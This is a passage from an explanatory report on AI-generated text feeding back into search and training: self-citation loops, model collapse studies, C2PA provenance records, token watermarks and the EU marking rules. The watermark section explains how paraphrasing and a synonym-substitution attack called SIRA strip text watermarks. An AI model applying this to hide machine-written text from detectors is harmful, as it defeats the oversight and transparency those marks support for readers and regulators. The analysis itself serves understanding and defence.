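The simulations also assume that in every round someone publishes an article based on the model's answer to the same question, and that nobody publishes anything else. The searchable pool could start with as few as five real pages and gain an article per round for up to 30 rounds, so it ended up consisting mostly of the model's own work. On the real web, such an article would compete with many other pages, including new ones by people. The 79.6% therefore measures how often answers converge when a model keeps retrieving its own articles. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved this happens outside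 the simulation.

People can also publish AI answers on the web in their own words. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article based on its list, a detector will classify the text as human, but the selection of films will still come from ChatGPT. Axios cites a study by Wharton business school researchers in which individuals who used ChatGPT had stronger ideas, but groups of users tended to converge on similar ones.

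### Which text gets picked

Druck and Smith's models strongly favored their own articles, but not AI text in general. In the second round, a model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human-written ones.

The model's own articles also answered the question more directly, which could explain the difference. The researchers therefore compared only pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance. The gap narrowed but remained, at 38.2% for the model's own articles and 13.3% for the rest. After they adjusted for eight quality ratings, being the model's own work still added about 26 percentage points, while being AI-generated added nothing. Models may favor text that shares their style or conclusions. The gap may also arise because each of the model's articles condenses all the other pages, and so supports more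 of the answer than any one of them does.

Search tools can favor AI text in the results they pass to a model. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with ten real web pages each and gradually added 20 articles per question by GPT-5 nano, which they had told to write like a search optimization specialist and include distinctive keywords from the real pages. When half of the pages were AI text, it made up 68% of the top ten results under BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and 76% when a language model ranked the pages. When two-thirds of the pages were AI text, it made up about 80% under both methods.

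Deliberately misleading articles, produced with a different set of prompts, reached the top ten far less often. When they made up two-thirds of the pages, they filled only 19% of the top ten under BM25 and less than 0.1% with the language model. So both methods favored AI articles that someone had optimized for the question, rather than AI text in general.

In some settings, models pick AI text less often than its share of the available text would predict. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write short papers, each of which could cite up to ten of 30 papers drawn at random from a collection. The collection began with 120 real papers, and the models' own papers were added after every round. By the end, only 8% of the 1,440 papers in the collection were real, but they received 15.6% of the citations. The models cited 63% of the real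 papers they were shown and about 30% of the generated ones.

This preference varied between models and was almost absent in GPT-4.1 mini. It also did not make up for the number of generated papers. Each set of 30 contained so few real papers that models cited an average of 1.5 of them, down from 9.9. Harm can therefore follow from the first premise even where the second is false.

### Less variety, equal accuracy

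Yu and colleagues also found that the agents' answers mostly did not get worse when most of the pages were AI text. With BM25, 68.2% of answers were correct when all the pages were real and 67.7% when two-thirds were AI text. When the language model ranked the pages, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.2%. With 1,000 questions, changes this small could be due to chance.

One reason is that the AI articles were better sources than the pages they displaced. A model that compared each page with the known answer marked 66.8% of the AI articles as correct, but only 51.7% of the real pages. In terms of accuracy, this contradicts the third premise. GPT-5 nano wrote each article from several of the real pages, which gave the article more chances to include the answer, so the difference probably doesn't mean that the model knew more than the original writers. A real page that was accurate but answered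 a different question would probably count as incorrect.

The experiment leaves out the most important part of a loop, the build-up of errors from round to round, because GPT-5 nano worked only from the real pages and not from earlier AI articles. The misleading articles lowered accuracy somewhat more, from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25. The model that wrote the answers almost never cited these articles, although it often had them in its context.

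Variety can also fall when every source is real. In the first round of Alemohammad and colleagues' study, before any generated papers were added, 11 models from three companies chose which of the 120 real papers to cite. The researchers had replaced the authors' names and hidden the citation counts, so the models could not simply pick well-known authors or highly cited papers. The most popular tenth of the papers still received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 of the papers uncited, though it saw each one about 30 times.

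The models largely agreed on which papers to favor, even across companies, much as models tend to choose the same wrong answers. As a result, even the best mixture of models still had 55% of the excess concentration. The researchers call this a citation monoculture. If many agents write literature reviews, the same few papers will appear in most of them, and later agents will keep finding those papers.

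Eight human experts who did part of the same task spread their citations about as evenly as random choice would. This suggests that the models' shared preferences are not simply what any competent reader would choose. However, one expert did most of the human work, and the comparison doesn't show that the experts chose better, since the models' preferences may reflect real differences in quality.

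### Errors that become permanent

An older simulation in *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) shows how stable accuracy can hide damage. The researchers started with a collection of human-written documents and a set of questions with known answers. Five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, answered the questions using a search tool. The researchers added the answers to the collection and repeated the process for ten rounds.

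The AI text improved search results at first. On one set of trivia questions, the share with the right answer in BM25's top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. But search results got worse over the following rounds. By the tenth, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, and on two question sets the right answer appeared in the top five about a fifth less often than after the first round. The models' answers, however, stayed about as accurate as before.

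Separating the questions the models got right from those they got wrong reconciles these findings. In both groups, the search results filled up with AI text that repeated the models' answers. Where those answers were wrong, the human documents that could have corrected them fell far down the rankings. After several rounds, the models' answers switched between right and wrong on fewer than 1% of questions in any round. A better agent that searched the same collection later would find the old mistakes at the top of the results, with little to contradict them.

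This simulation included no corrections, so it assumes the fourth premise and cannot test it. People do publish corrections on the real web, and in Full Fact's test most of the major chatbot errors came before it published its fact-checks. But fact-checkers choose claims that many people have seen, and they may never check a wrong load rating for a rare bearing. The fourth premise is therefore most likely to hold on obscure subjects, where AI text also has the least other text to compete with.

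### How training on AI text can lead to collapse

Training on AI output raises the same questions over a longer timescale. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in successive models trained on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

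The main cause is that a sample never contains everything. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on these documents cannot learn the fact.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens for a model that only counts words. The table applies their formula to 100 rounds of training, each using only the previous model's output.

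| Times the word occurs in the original text | Chance that it survives 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

Rare words disappear early, while common ones last for a very long time. Shumailov and colleagues also describe two causes that more data would not fix. A model may be too simple to represent the data, or the training method may introduce its own errors.

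### A bell curve that shrinks and drifts

Numbers that follow a bell curve, such as the measured widths of many bearings, show both kinds of loss at once. A bell curve has a center (the mean) and a spread, which the variance measures. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. If it fits each curve by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/100 per round. After 100 rounds it is

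0.99^100 = 0.37

or 37% of the original. The shrinkage occurs because the program measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which is always a little closer to the sample than the true mean is.

Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100 when they compute the variance. Shumailov et al. and Suresh et al. both use this correction, which keeps the expected variance constant. Even so, the spread eventually vanishes in practically every run. A typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up.

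The center also moves. With maximum likelihood, its typical distance from the true mean after 100 rounds is about 0.8 times the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance). The output therefore becomes less accurate as well as less varied.

Both are slow when the samples are large. With 10,000 numbers per round instead of 100, the curve would keep 99% of its variance after 100 rounds. Increasing the sample size each round can prevent the collapse, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

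Shumailov and colleagues also tested real language. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for several generations. The later models predicted real text less well. They produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

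The researchers may have made this worse by having the models search for highly probable continuations, which leaves out unusual text from the start. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models degraded only slightly.

### Why keeping the original data helps

In most early experiments, each model's output replaced all earlier data, but developers can keep the earlier web data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the earlier data with adding the output to it.

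Their mathematical case is linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Let E be the expected squared error of the first model's predictions, after training on real data. If there are d inputs and T examples, and the noise in the data has variance σ², then E = σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1). After n rounds of training, the error is

if new data replace the old: E × n

if new data join the old: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

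The second sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), however many rounds there are, because the data from round i make up only 1/i of everything collected by then. Their noise moves the model's weights only 1/i as far, so it adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error.

More data alone would not achieve this. The researchers also considered a model trained on equally large data sets containing only the latest synthetic data. Its error is E × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows slowly but without limit.

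| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × E | 1 × E | 1 × E |
| 5 | 5 × E | 2.3 × E | 1.46 × E |
| 10 | 10 × E | 2.9 × E | 1.55 × E |
| 100 | 100 × E | 5.2 × E | 1.63 × E |

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, using each model's stories to train the next. The error rose with every round and the text became garbled when the new stories replaced the earlier ones, but the error stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data more than the value of human writing.

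Models can lose variety even when their error stays limited. In models that generate faces, adding to the data slowed the decline but did not stop it. The pictures still differed in major features, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and synthetic data does worse than one trained only on real data.

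Keeping old data also cannot help with new subjects. An archive from 2021 has nothing about a bearing released in 2027. If AI systems write most of the first pages about that bearing, there is little human writing to keep. The regression result does not cover this case, because it assumes the first round of data is real and the truth never changes.

### How much harm a small share does

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds much worse: as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. They too studied regression, but with a fixed share of synthetic data that differ systematically from real data. When there is plenty of data, the extra error is approximately

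extra error = (synthetic share)² × mismatch

where the mismatch measures how far the relationship in the synthetic data is from the true one. It behaves like the bias in the bearing reviews, since a larger data set with the same mixture does not reduce it. This is what the researchers mean by collapse.

But the extra error is tiny when the synthetic share is small. If training only on synthetic data adds an error of 1, a 50% share adds 0.25, a 10% share adds 0.01 and a 1% share adds 0.0001. If the noise variance in the data is also 1, the ordinary error from limited data is about the number of weights in the model divided by the number of examples. A 1% share therefore adds more error than limited data does only when there are more than 10,000 examples per weight. The extra error disappears if the synthetic data match the real data. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that synthetic data often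 harm larger models more, though they predict from theory that this reverses beyond a certain size.

The two results do not contradict each other, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data can still remove it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers (*Position*, 2025). In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that adding to the data prevents collapse.

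Schaeffer also worked on the earlier paper with Gerstgrasser, so the review is not neutral. Schaeffer and coauthors argue that the worst predictions depend on deleting all real data after every round, which nobody does. They expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they do expect models to lose some rare content, and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

### Filtered and deliberate synthetic data

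Developers can also check synthetic data before training on it, an approach that *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) and several other papers study. This can make the fourth premise false, because a verifier with information the model lacks can remove errors between rounds.

A verifier can improve accuracy and reduce variety at the same time. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, of which 800 are true, and 80 of the true ones concern rare subjects. The verifier rejects 90% of the false statements and 5% of the true ones on common subjects. It also rejects half of the true statements on rare subjects, because it cannot confirm them. Of the 744 statements that remain, fewer than 3% are false, down from 20%. But the share of true statements on rare subjects has fallen from 8% to about 5%, and would fall further if the process continued.

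The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports large-scale experiments with a single round of training. Adding model-rephrased web text to the training data could speed up learning considerably, but adding textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made results worse. A plausible reason is that rephrased pages keep facts from the human originals, while the textbook-style text can contain only what the model learned in training. These results are evidence against the claim that synthetic data is always harmful, but a single round cannot show whether harm builds up over repeated rounds.

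Some developers now train language models entirely on synthetic text, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for doing so. Unlike developers who collect AI text from the web by accident, they choose which model writes the text, what material it works from, and what to throw away.

### Signs of collapse in deployed models

It is hard to tell whether any of this has affected the models that people use. Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion is a forecast based on the conditions in which companies train models, not a measurement of the models. A general decline seems unlikely, since newer models do better on many tests, including tests of long web searches.

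Average scores are a poor measure of how well a model retains rare content, however. If a model forgot half of the facts that make up 1% of a test, its score would fall by only half a point, and improvements elsewhere could easily hide that. The citation monoculture is a sign of narrowness in models that companies have released, but Alemohammad and colleagues could not determine where the shared preference came from. The models may have learned it from human citation habits, without any feedback loop.

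A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on recent web text and one on the same text with the AI-written pages replaced by human-written pages on the same subjects. Researchers would then need to test both models on facts that appear on only a few pages, and separately count how many different answers each gives to questions with no single right answer. Detectors that miss a large share of AI text would leave some of it in the supposedly human set, making differences between the models harder to detect.

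## What can be learned from knowing where information came from

Without a record of a page's origin, a detector has to guess from the wording whether a model wrote it. Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. It can establish who published the content, whether anyone altered it afterwards and whether a machine made it, but not whether it is true.

### A signature on a false number

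Suppose Birch digitally signs its press release, which gives Alder's bearing a load rating of 31 kilonewtons. An agent can then be sure that Birch published the release and that nobody has changed it since, but the rating may still be wrong.

Knowing that a machine made something doesn't show whether it is true either. If a language model condenses Alder's catalogue into ten lines and copies every figure correctly, an agent that rejects the summary because a machine wrote it loses true information. A genuine photograph can also mislead. Birch could publish a picture of a cracked bearing with a caption that names the wrong manufacturer. A record of when the camera took the picture would reveal a wrong year in the caption, but it can't show who made the bearing.

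Provenance helps most against impersonation. AOG Technics doctored genuine certificates, and a doctored file no longer matches its digital signature. AOG could have signed its forgeries with its own key, but the signature would then have led to AOG instead of the manufacturer. In the earlier example of cheap forgery, 90% of sound bearings and 60% of unsound ones had a certificate, so a certificate multiplied the odds that a bearing was sound by only 1.5. If the agent accepts only certificates that the manufacturer has signed, and this reduces the 60% to 3%, a certificate multiplies the odds by 30. A bearing that was as likely to be sound as not then has a 97% chance of being sound. The remaining 3% of unsound bearings with accepted certificates would include those the manufacturer certified by mistake.

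### How a signed record works

The best-known standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A camera or program creates one as follows:

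1. It writes down the statements, such as which device took the picture and when.
2. It computes a hash of each statement and of the file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data, and changing a single digit in a document produces a completely different one.
3. It lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
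4. It attaches a certificate, in which an organization that readers already trust confirms whose key it is.
5. When someone edits the file, the editing program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one. The manifests together form the edit history.

To check the file, a program computes the hashes again. If someone has changed a load rating from 31 to 40, the new hash doesn't match the signed one, and the forger can't sign a new list without the private key. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the program also checks the time-stamp, whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, and the records of any files used to make this one.

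According to the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signature on a picture's provenance record comes from the company whose software or hardware made the record. Naming the photographer requires a separate statement. A valid signature from a camera maker therefore shows that its device made the record, but the company has not checked what the picture shows.

The standard also guarantees less than people sometimes assume. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds only two security claims in it. A checker can detect whether the record has been tampered with, and whether the file has changed outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions that the hash does not cover. A fake image can also have an accurate record, because if someone photographs it on a screen, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph.

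The record is easy to lose because it is part of the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the content. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it. The picture looks the same afterwards, but an agent can no longer tell who signed it, when they signed it, or what edits had been made before then. The agent also can't distinguish a genuine photograph that has lost its record from a fake that never had one.

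### A watermark made of word choices

Plain text cannot store metadata, so developers mark it through the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would work equally well. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that a watermarking system influences which tokens the model chooses in order to leave a detectable pattern.

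In a simple version of watermarking, a secret key and the previous token together select a random quarter of the vocabulary as "green". The system then adds a bonus to the score of every green token. With a bonus of 1.5, a setting used in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026), each green token becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to non-green tokens. If a green token and a non-green token would each have had a 50% chance, the bonus raises the green token's chance to 82%.

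The bonus has little effect when the next token is nearly certain. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability to a token that isn't green, and all the alternatives are green. The bonus raises their combined probability only from 1% to about 4%. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, therefore describes factual answers and computer code as impossible to watermark. An example would be a short answer that gives a bearing's load rating.

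A detector that knows the key counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, about a quarter of the tokens are green by chance. For a text of T tokens, the test score is

z = (green tokens − 0.25 × T) ÷ √(T × 0.25 × 0.75)

The z-score expresses the excess as a multiple of the typical chance variation. Suppose 90 tokens in a 200-token text are green. Chance alone would produce 50 on average, with a typical variation of 6.12, so the excess is 40 and z = 40/6.12 = 6.5. An unmarked text would score this high less than once in a billion times. Watermark detectors raise fewer false alarms than detectors that judge style because, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out, a person is far more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a watermark.

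Paraphrasing weakens the watermark. Each token helps determine which tokens count as green in the next position, so replacing one word also disrupts the test for the next. Suppose 40% of the tokens survive a paraphrase along with the token before them. Of these, 45% are still green, but the share among the other tokens falls back to 25%, so the overall share drops to 33%. The table gives the resulting scores. A detector might report a watermark at a score of 4, which roughly one unmarked text in 10,000 reaches by chance.

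| Length in tokens | Score of the original | Score after one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 5.8 |

The original text reaches a score of 4 at about 75 tokens, and the paraphrased text at about 470. A second paraphrase of the same kind would raise the required length to about 2,900 tokens, or about 2,200 words.

Deliberate attacks do more damage. According to the survey, an attack called SIRA removes nearly all watermarks of this type by substituting synonyms. Watermarks based on the meaning of whole sentences survive paraphrasing better but take more computation.

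A watermark that survives small edits is also easier to misuse. Someone can take a watermarked text that correctly gives a rating of 31 and change the number to 40 without removing the watermark. The detector will still correctly attribute the text to the company's model, and readers may blame the model for the false number.

### Marking in 2026

In June, *AI Watermarking* (2026) described the marking of AI output as limited but growing, and most common for images. It has since spread to text, largely because of European law. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced marks for images in May, for audio in July and for text in the EU in October. Anthropic watermarks the text of its newer Claude models and has been adding the mark to older ones. According to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, Anthropic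 uses a version of SynthID, a Google DeepMind system that Google already applies to most of its own AI output.

Watermarks still don't cover all AI-generated text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. People who run an open model on their own computers can usually skip the watermarking step.

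### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, the businesses and other professional users who publish the systems' output. Providers must put a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must do the same for AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken responsibility for it. The table is based on the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

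| Content | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake picture, audio or video | yes | yes |
| AI text on a matter of public interest, without human review | yes | yes |
| The same text after human review | yes | no |
| Source code | no | no |
| Output that only machines exchange and process | no | no |

These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. As of December 2, the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking, according to *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng).

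*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that providers can follow to show that they comply. It calls for two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark, on pictures, audio, video and text in formats that can hold metadata. Plain text longer than 200 tokens needs only a watermark. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that, according to Bontcheva, watermarking harms quality only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the threshold, about 150 words, with major providers.

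The code is weaker on what happens after publication. It encourages but does not require signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata, although uploading is one of the main ways records are lost. Providers must offer a free detection tool, though small ones may charge heavy users. For plain text, they may restrict the tool to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. Providers have until February 2, 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

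The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organizations had signed at least one section of the code by November 18. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the 103 that had signed the section for providers. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish open models, were not on the list. The law still applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output in the EU, but those that haven't signed have to show compliance in some other way.

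China relies more on labels that readers can see. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), a 2025 national standard requires explicit labels on AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual environments, and specifies each label's position, content, and size or volume. An agent can read a visible label on a text without a secret key or special software. But anyone who copies the text can leave out the label, unlike a watermark, which is in the wording itself.

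### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia's volunteer editors went further than labeling. On March 20, 2026, the English-language edition banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. The previous rule had covered only articles written from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Their stated reason was that such text often violates the site's core content policies. Editors were also handling a growing number of reports about AI text.

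Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic corrections to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that a model can change the meaning of a passage so that the cited sources no longer support it. The German edition adopted its own ban in February by a majority of almost two-thirds.

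Wikipedia has no reliable way to tell who or what wrote a paragraph. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors should not reject an article for its style alone, because some people write like language models. They should check whether the text meets the content policies and look at the author's recent edits. Editors therefore still have to do much of the work they would do without a ban, such as checking whether the sources support the text. The ban can save them work when the text's origin is obvious, because they no longer need to debate whether AI text is allowed.

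The ban could slow the feedback loop for agents that read Wikipedia but not stop it, because an editor may cite a web page without knowing that a model wrote it.

### What an agent gains

**Tracing copies to one origin.** Suppose ten dealers publish a data sheet saying that Alder's bearing meets the standard. If a signed history shows that all ten files are copies of Alder's own data sheet, the agent can count them as one report. Without this history, the agent could infer copying only from shared mistakes, which takes many answers from each source. But if a dealer retypes the figures into a web page, no record connects that page to the original.

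**Dating a claim.** A trustworthy time-stamp shows that a file existed by a certain date. It would show that Alder's price list is at least two years old, even if a dealer has put it on a new page. A recent time-stamp doesn't show that a document is new, because Birch can sign an old press release today. Time-stamps from first publication would also have helped researchers with the two overlapping articles about a bicycle brand, because they couldn't tell which came first.

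**Excluding an agent's own earlier output.** In the simulations of repeated retrieval, models strongly favored articles based on their own answers. A watermark can't fully solve this problem. Uuk reports that Claude's watermark carries no information that identifies a person, organization or conversation, so an agent built on Claude could at best learn that some copy of Claude probably wrote a page. Excluding all such pages would also exclude accurate ones written for other people. The agent could instead keep a log of everything it has published and compare new pages with it. This works for close copies, but not when a journalist turns the agent's recommendations into a new article.

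Current rules do little to make these marks available to agents. The code guarantees certain experts access to text detectors, but not purchasing agents, and messages exchanged only between machines don't need marks. OpenAI does let developers build checks for pictures and audio made with its tools into their own software.

An ordinary program should check where a document came from, for example by verifying its signature, before the model reads it. A signature is either valid or not, so a language model doesn't need to make that decision. Agents that saw reliability labels on false search results hardly changed their behavior, and Claude Mythos 5 misjudged websites' genuine proofs of identity during the 2026 security incidents.

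### What a missing label means

A missing provenance record is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine items have one. The usual objection to provenance, that a missing record proves nothing, is therefore close to true only when few genuine items have one. Suppose 2% of genuine photographs still have a valid record when they reach the agent, and no fakes do. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a photograph is genuine by 0.98, which is practically no evidence. If 95% of genuine photographs kept their records, the factor would be 0.05, and a missing record would be strong evidence of a fake.

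*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that treating a missing provenance record as suspicious would require provenance tools for all content, human and synthetic, and hosts that preserve the records. The web is far from meeting these conditions. An agent that buys from a single manufacturer, such as Alder, can start treating missing records as suspicious sooner. If Alder signs every certificate and says so on its website, an unsigned Alder certificate is a good reason to call Alder before paying.

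Dishonest publishers won't label their AI-generated pages, so labeled pages can be more accurate than unlabeled ones. Suppose there are 1,000 human-written pages, 900 AI pages from honest publishers and 100 from dishonest ones. The human-written pages and the honest AI pages are each false 5% of the time, and the dishonest pages 60% of the time. If only the honest AI pages carry labels, 5% of the labeled pages are false, compared with 10% of the unlabeled ones (110 out of 1,100). An agent that avoided labeled pages would avoid the more accurate group. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever labeling is easy to evade and honest publishers comply.

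A label can also give a false claim undeserved authority. The critique of C2PA warns that some promotional material and statements by supporters have overstated what the standard delivers, so the public and policymakers may trust it too much. If true and false claims are equally likely to have a valid signature, the signature doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. The signature becomes useful when the agent knows something about the signer, such as how often its earlier claims were right. Provenance lets the agent match each claim to the right signer's track record, which it can't do if anyone can publish under Alder's name.

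### Anonymous sources

Some people have good reasons to hide where information came from. Suppose an Alder employee photographs faulty bearings that the company is about to ship. The camera's record could reveal the device and the time, which might be enough for Alder to identify the employee. Removing the record protects the employee but makes the photograph look fake to an agent that distrusts unsigned pictures. The more widely people use provenance records, the more suspicious a photograph without one looks.

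The conflict is sharper for systems that track users. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) discusses having AI companies record which account generated which content, so that investigators can trace misuse. The paper notes that such records raise privacy concerns and that the method fails when people run open models themselves, so it would expose ordinary users more reliably than determined offenders. The European code makes these logs optional, limits them to the output and requires signatories to respect the protection of journalists' sources.

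Provenance doesn't always have to name a person. A watermark can show that a model was involved without revealing who used it. The C2PA standard also lets someone remove a statement from a provenance record and sign the updated version, according to its guidance for developers. A newspaper could check the employee's photograph, remove the identifying details and publish the picture under its own signature. An agent could then no longer examine the original evidence, so it would have to rely on the newspaper's track record of checking such pictures.
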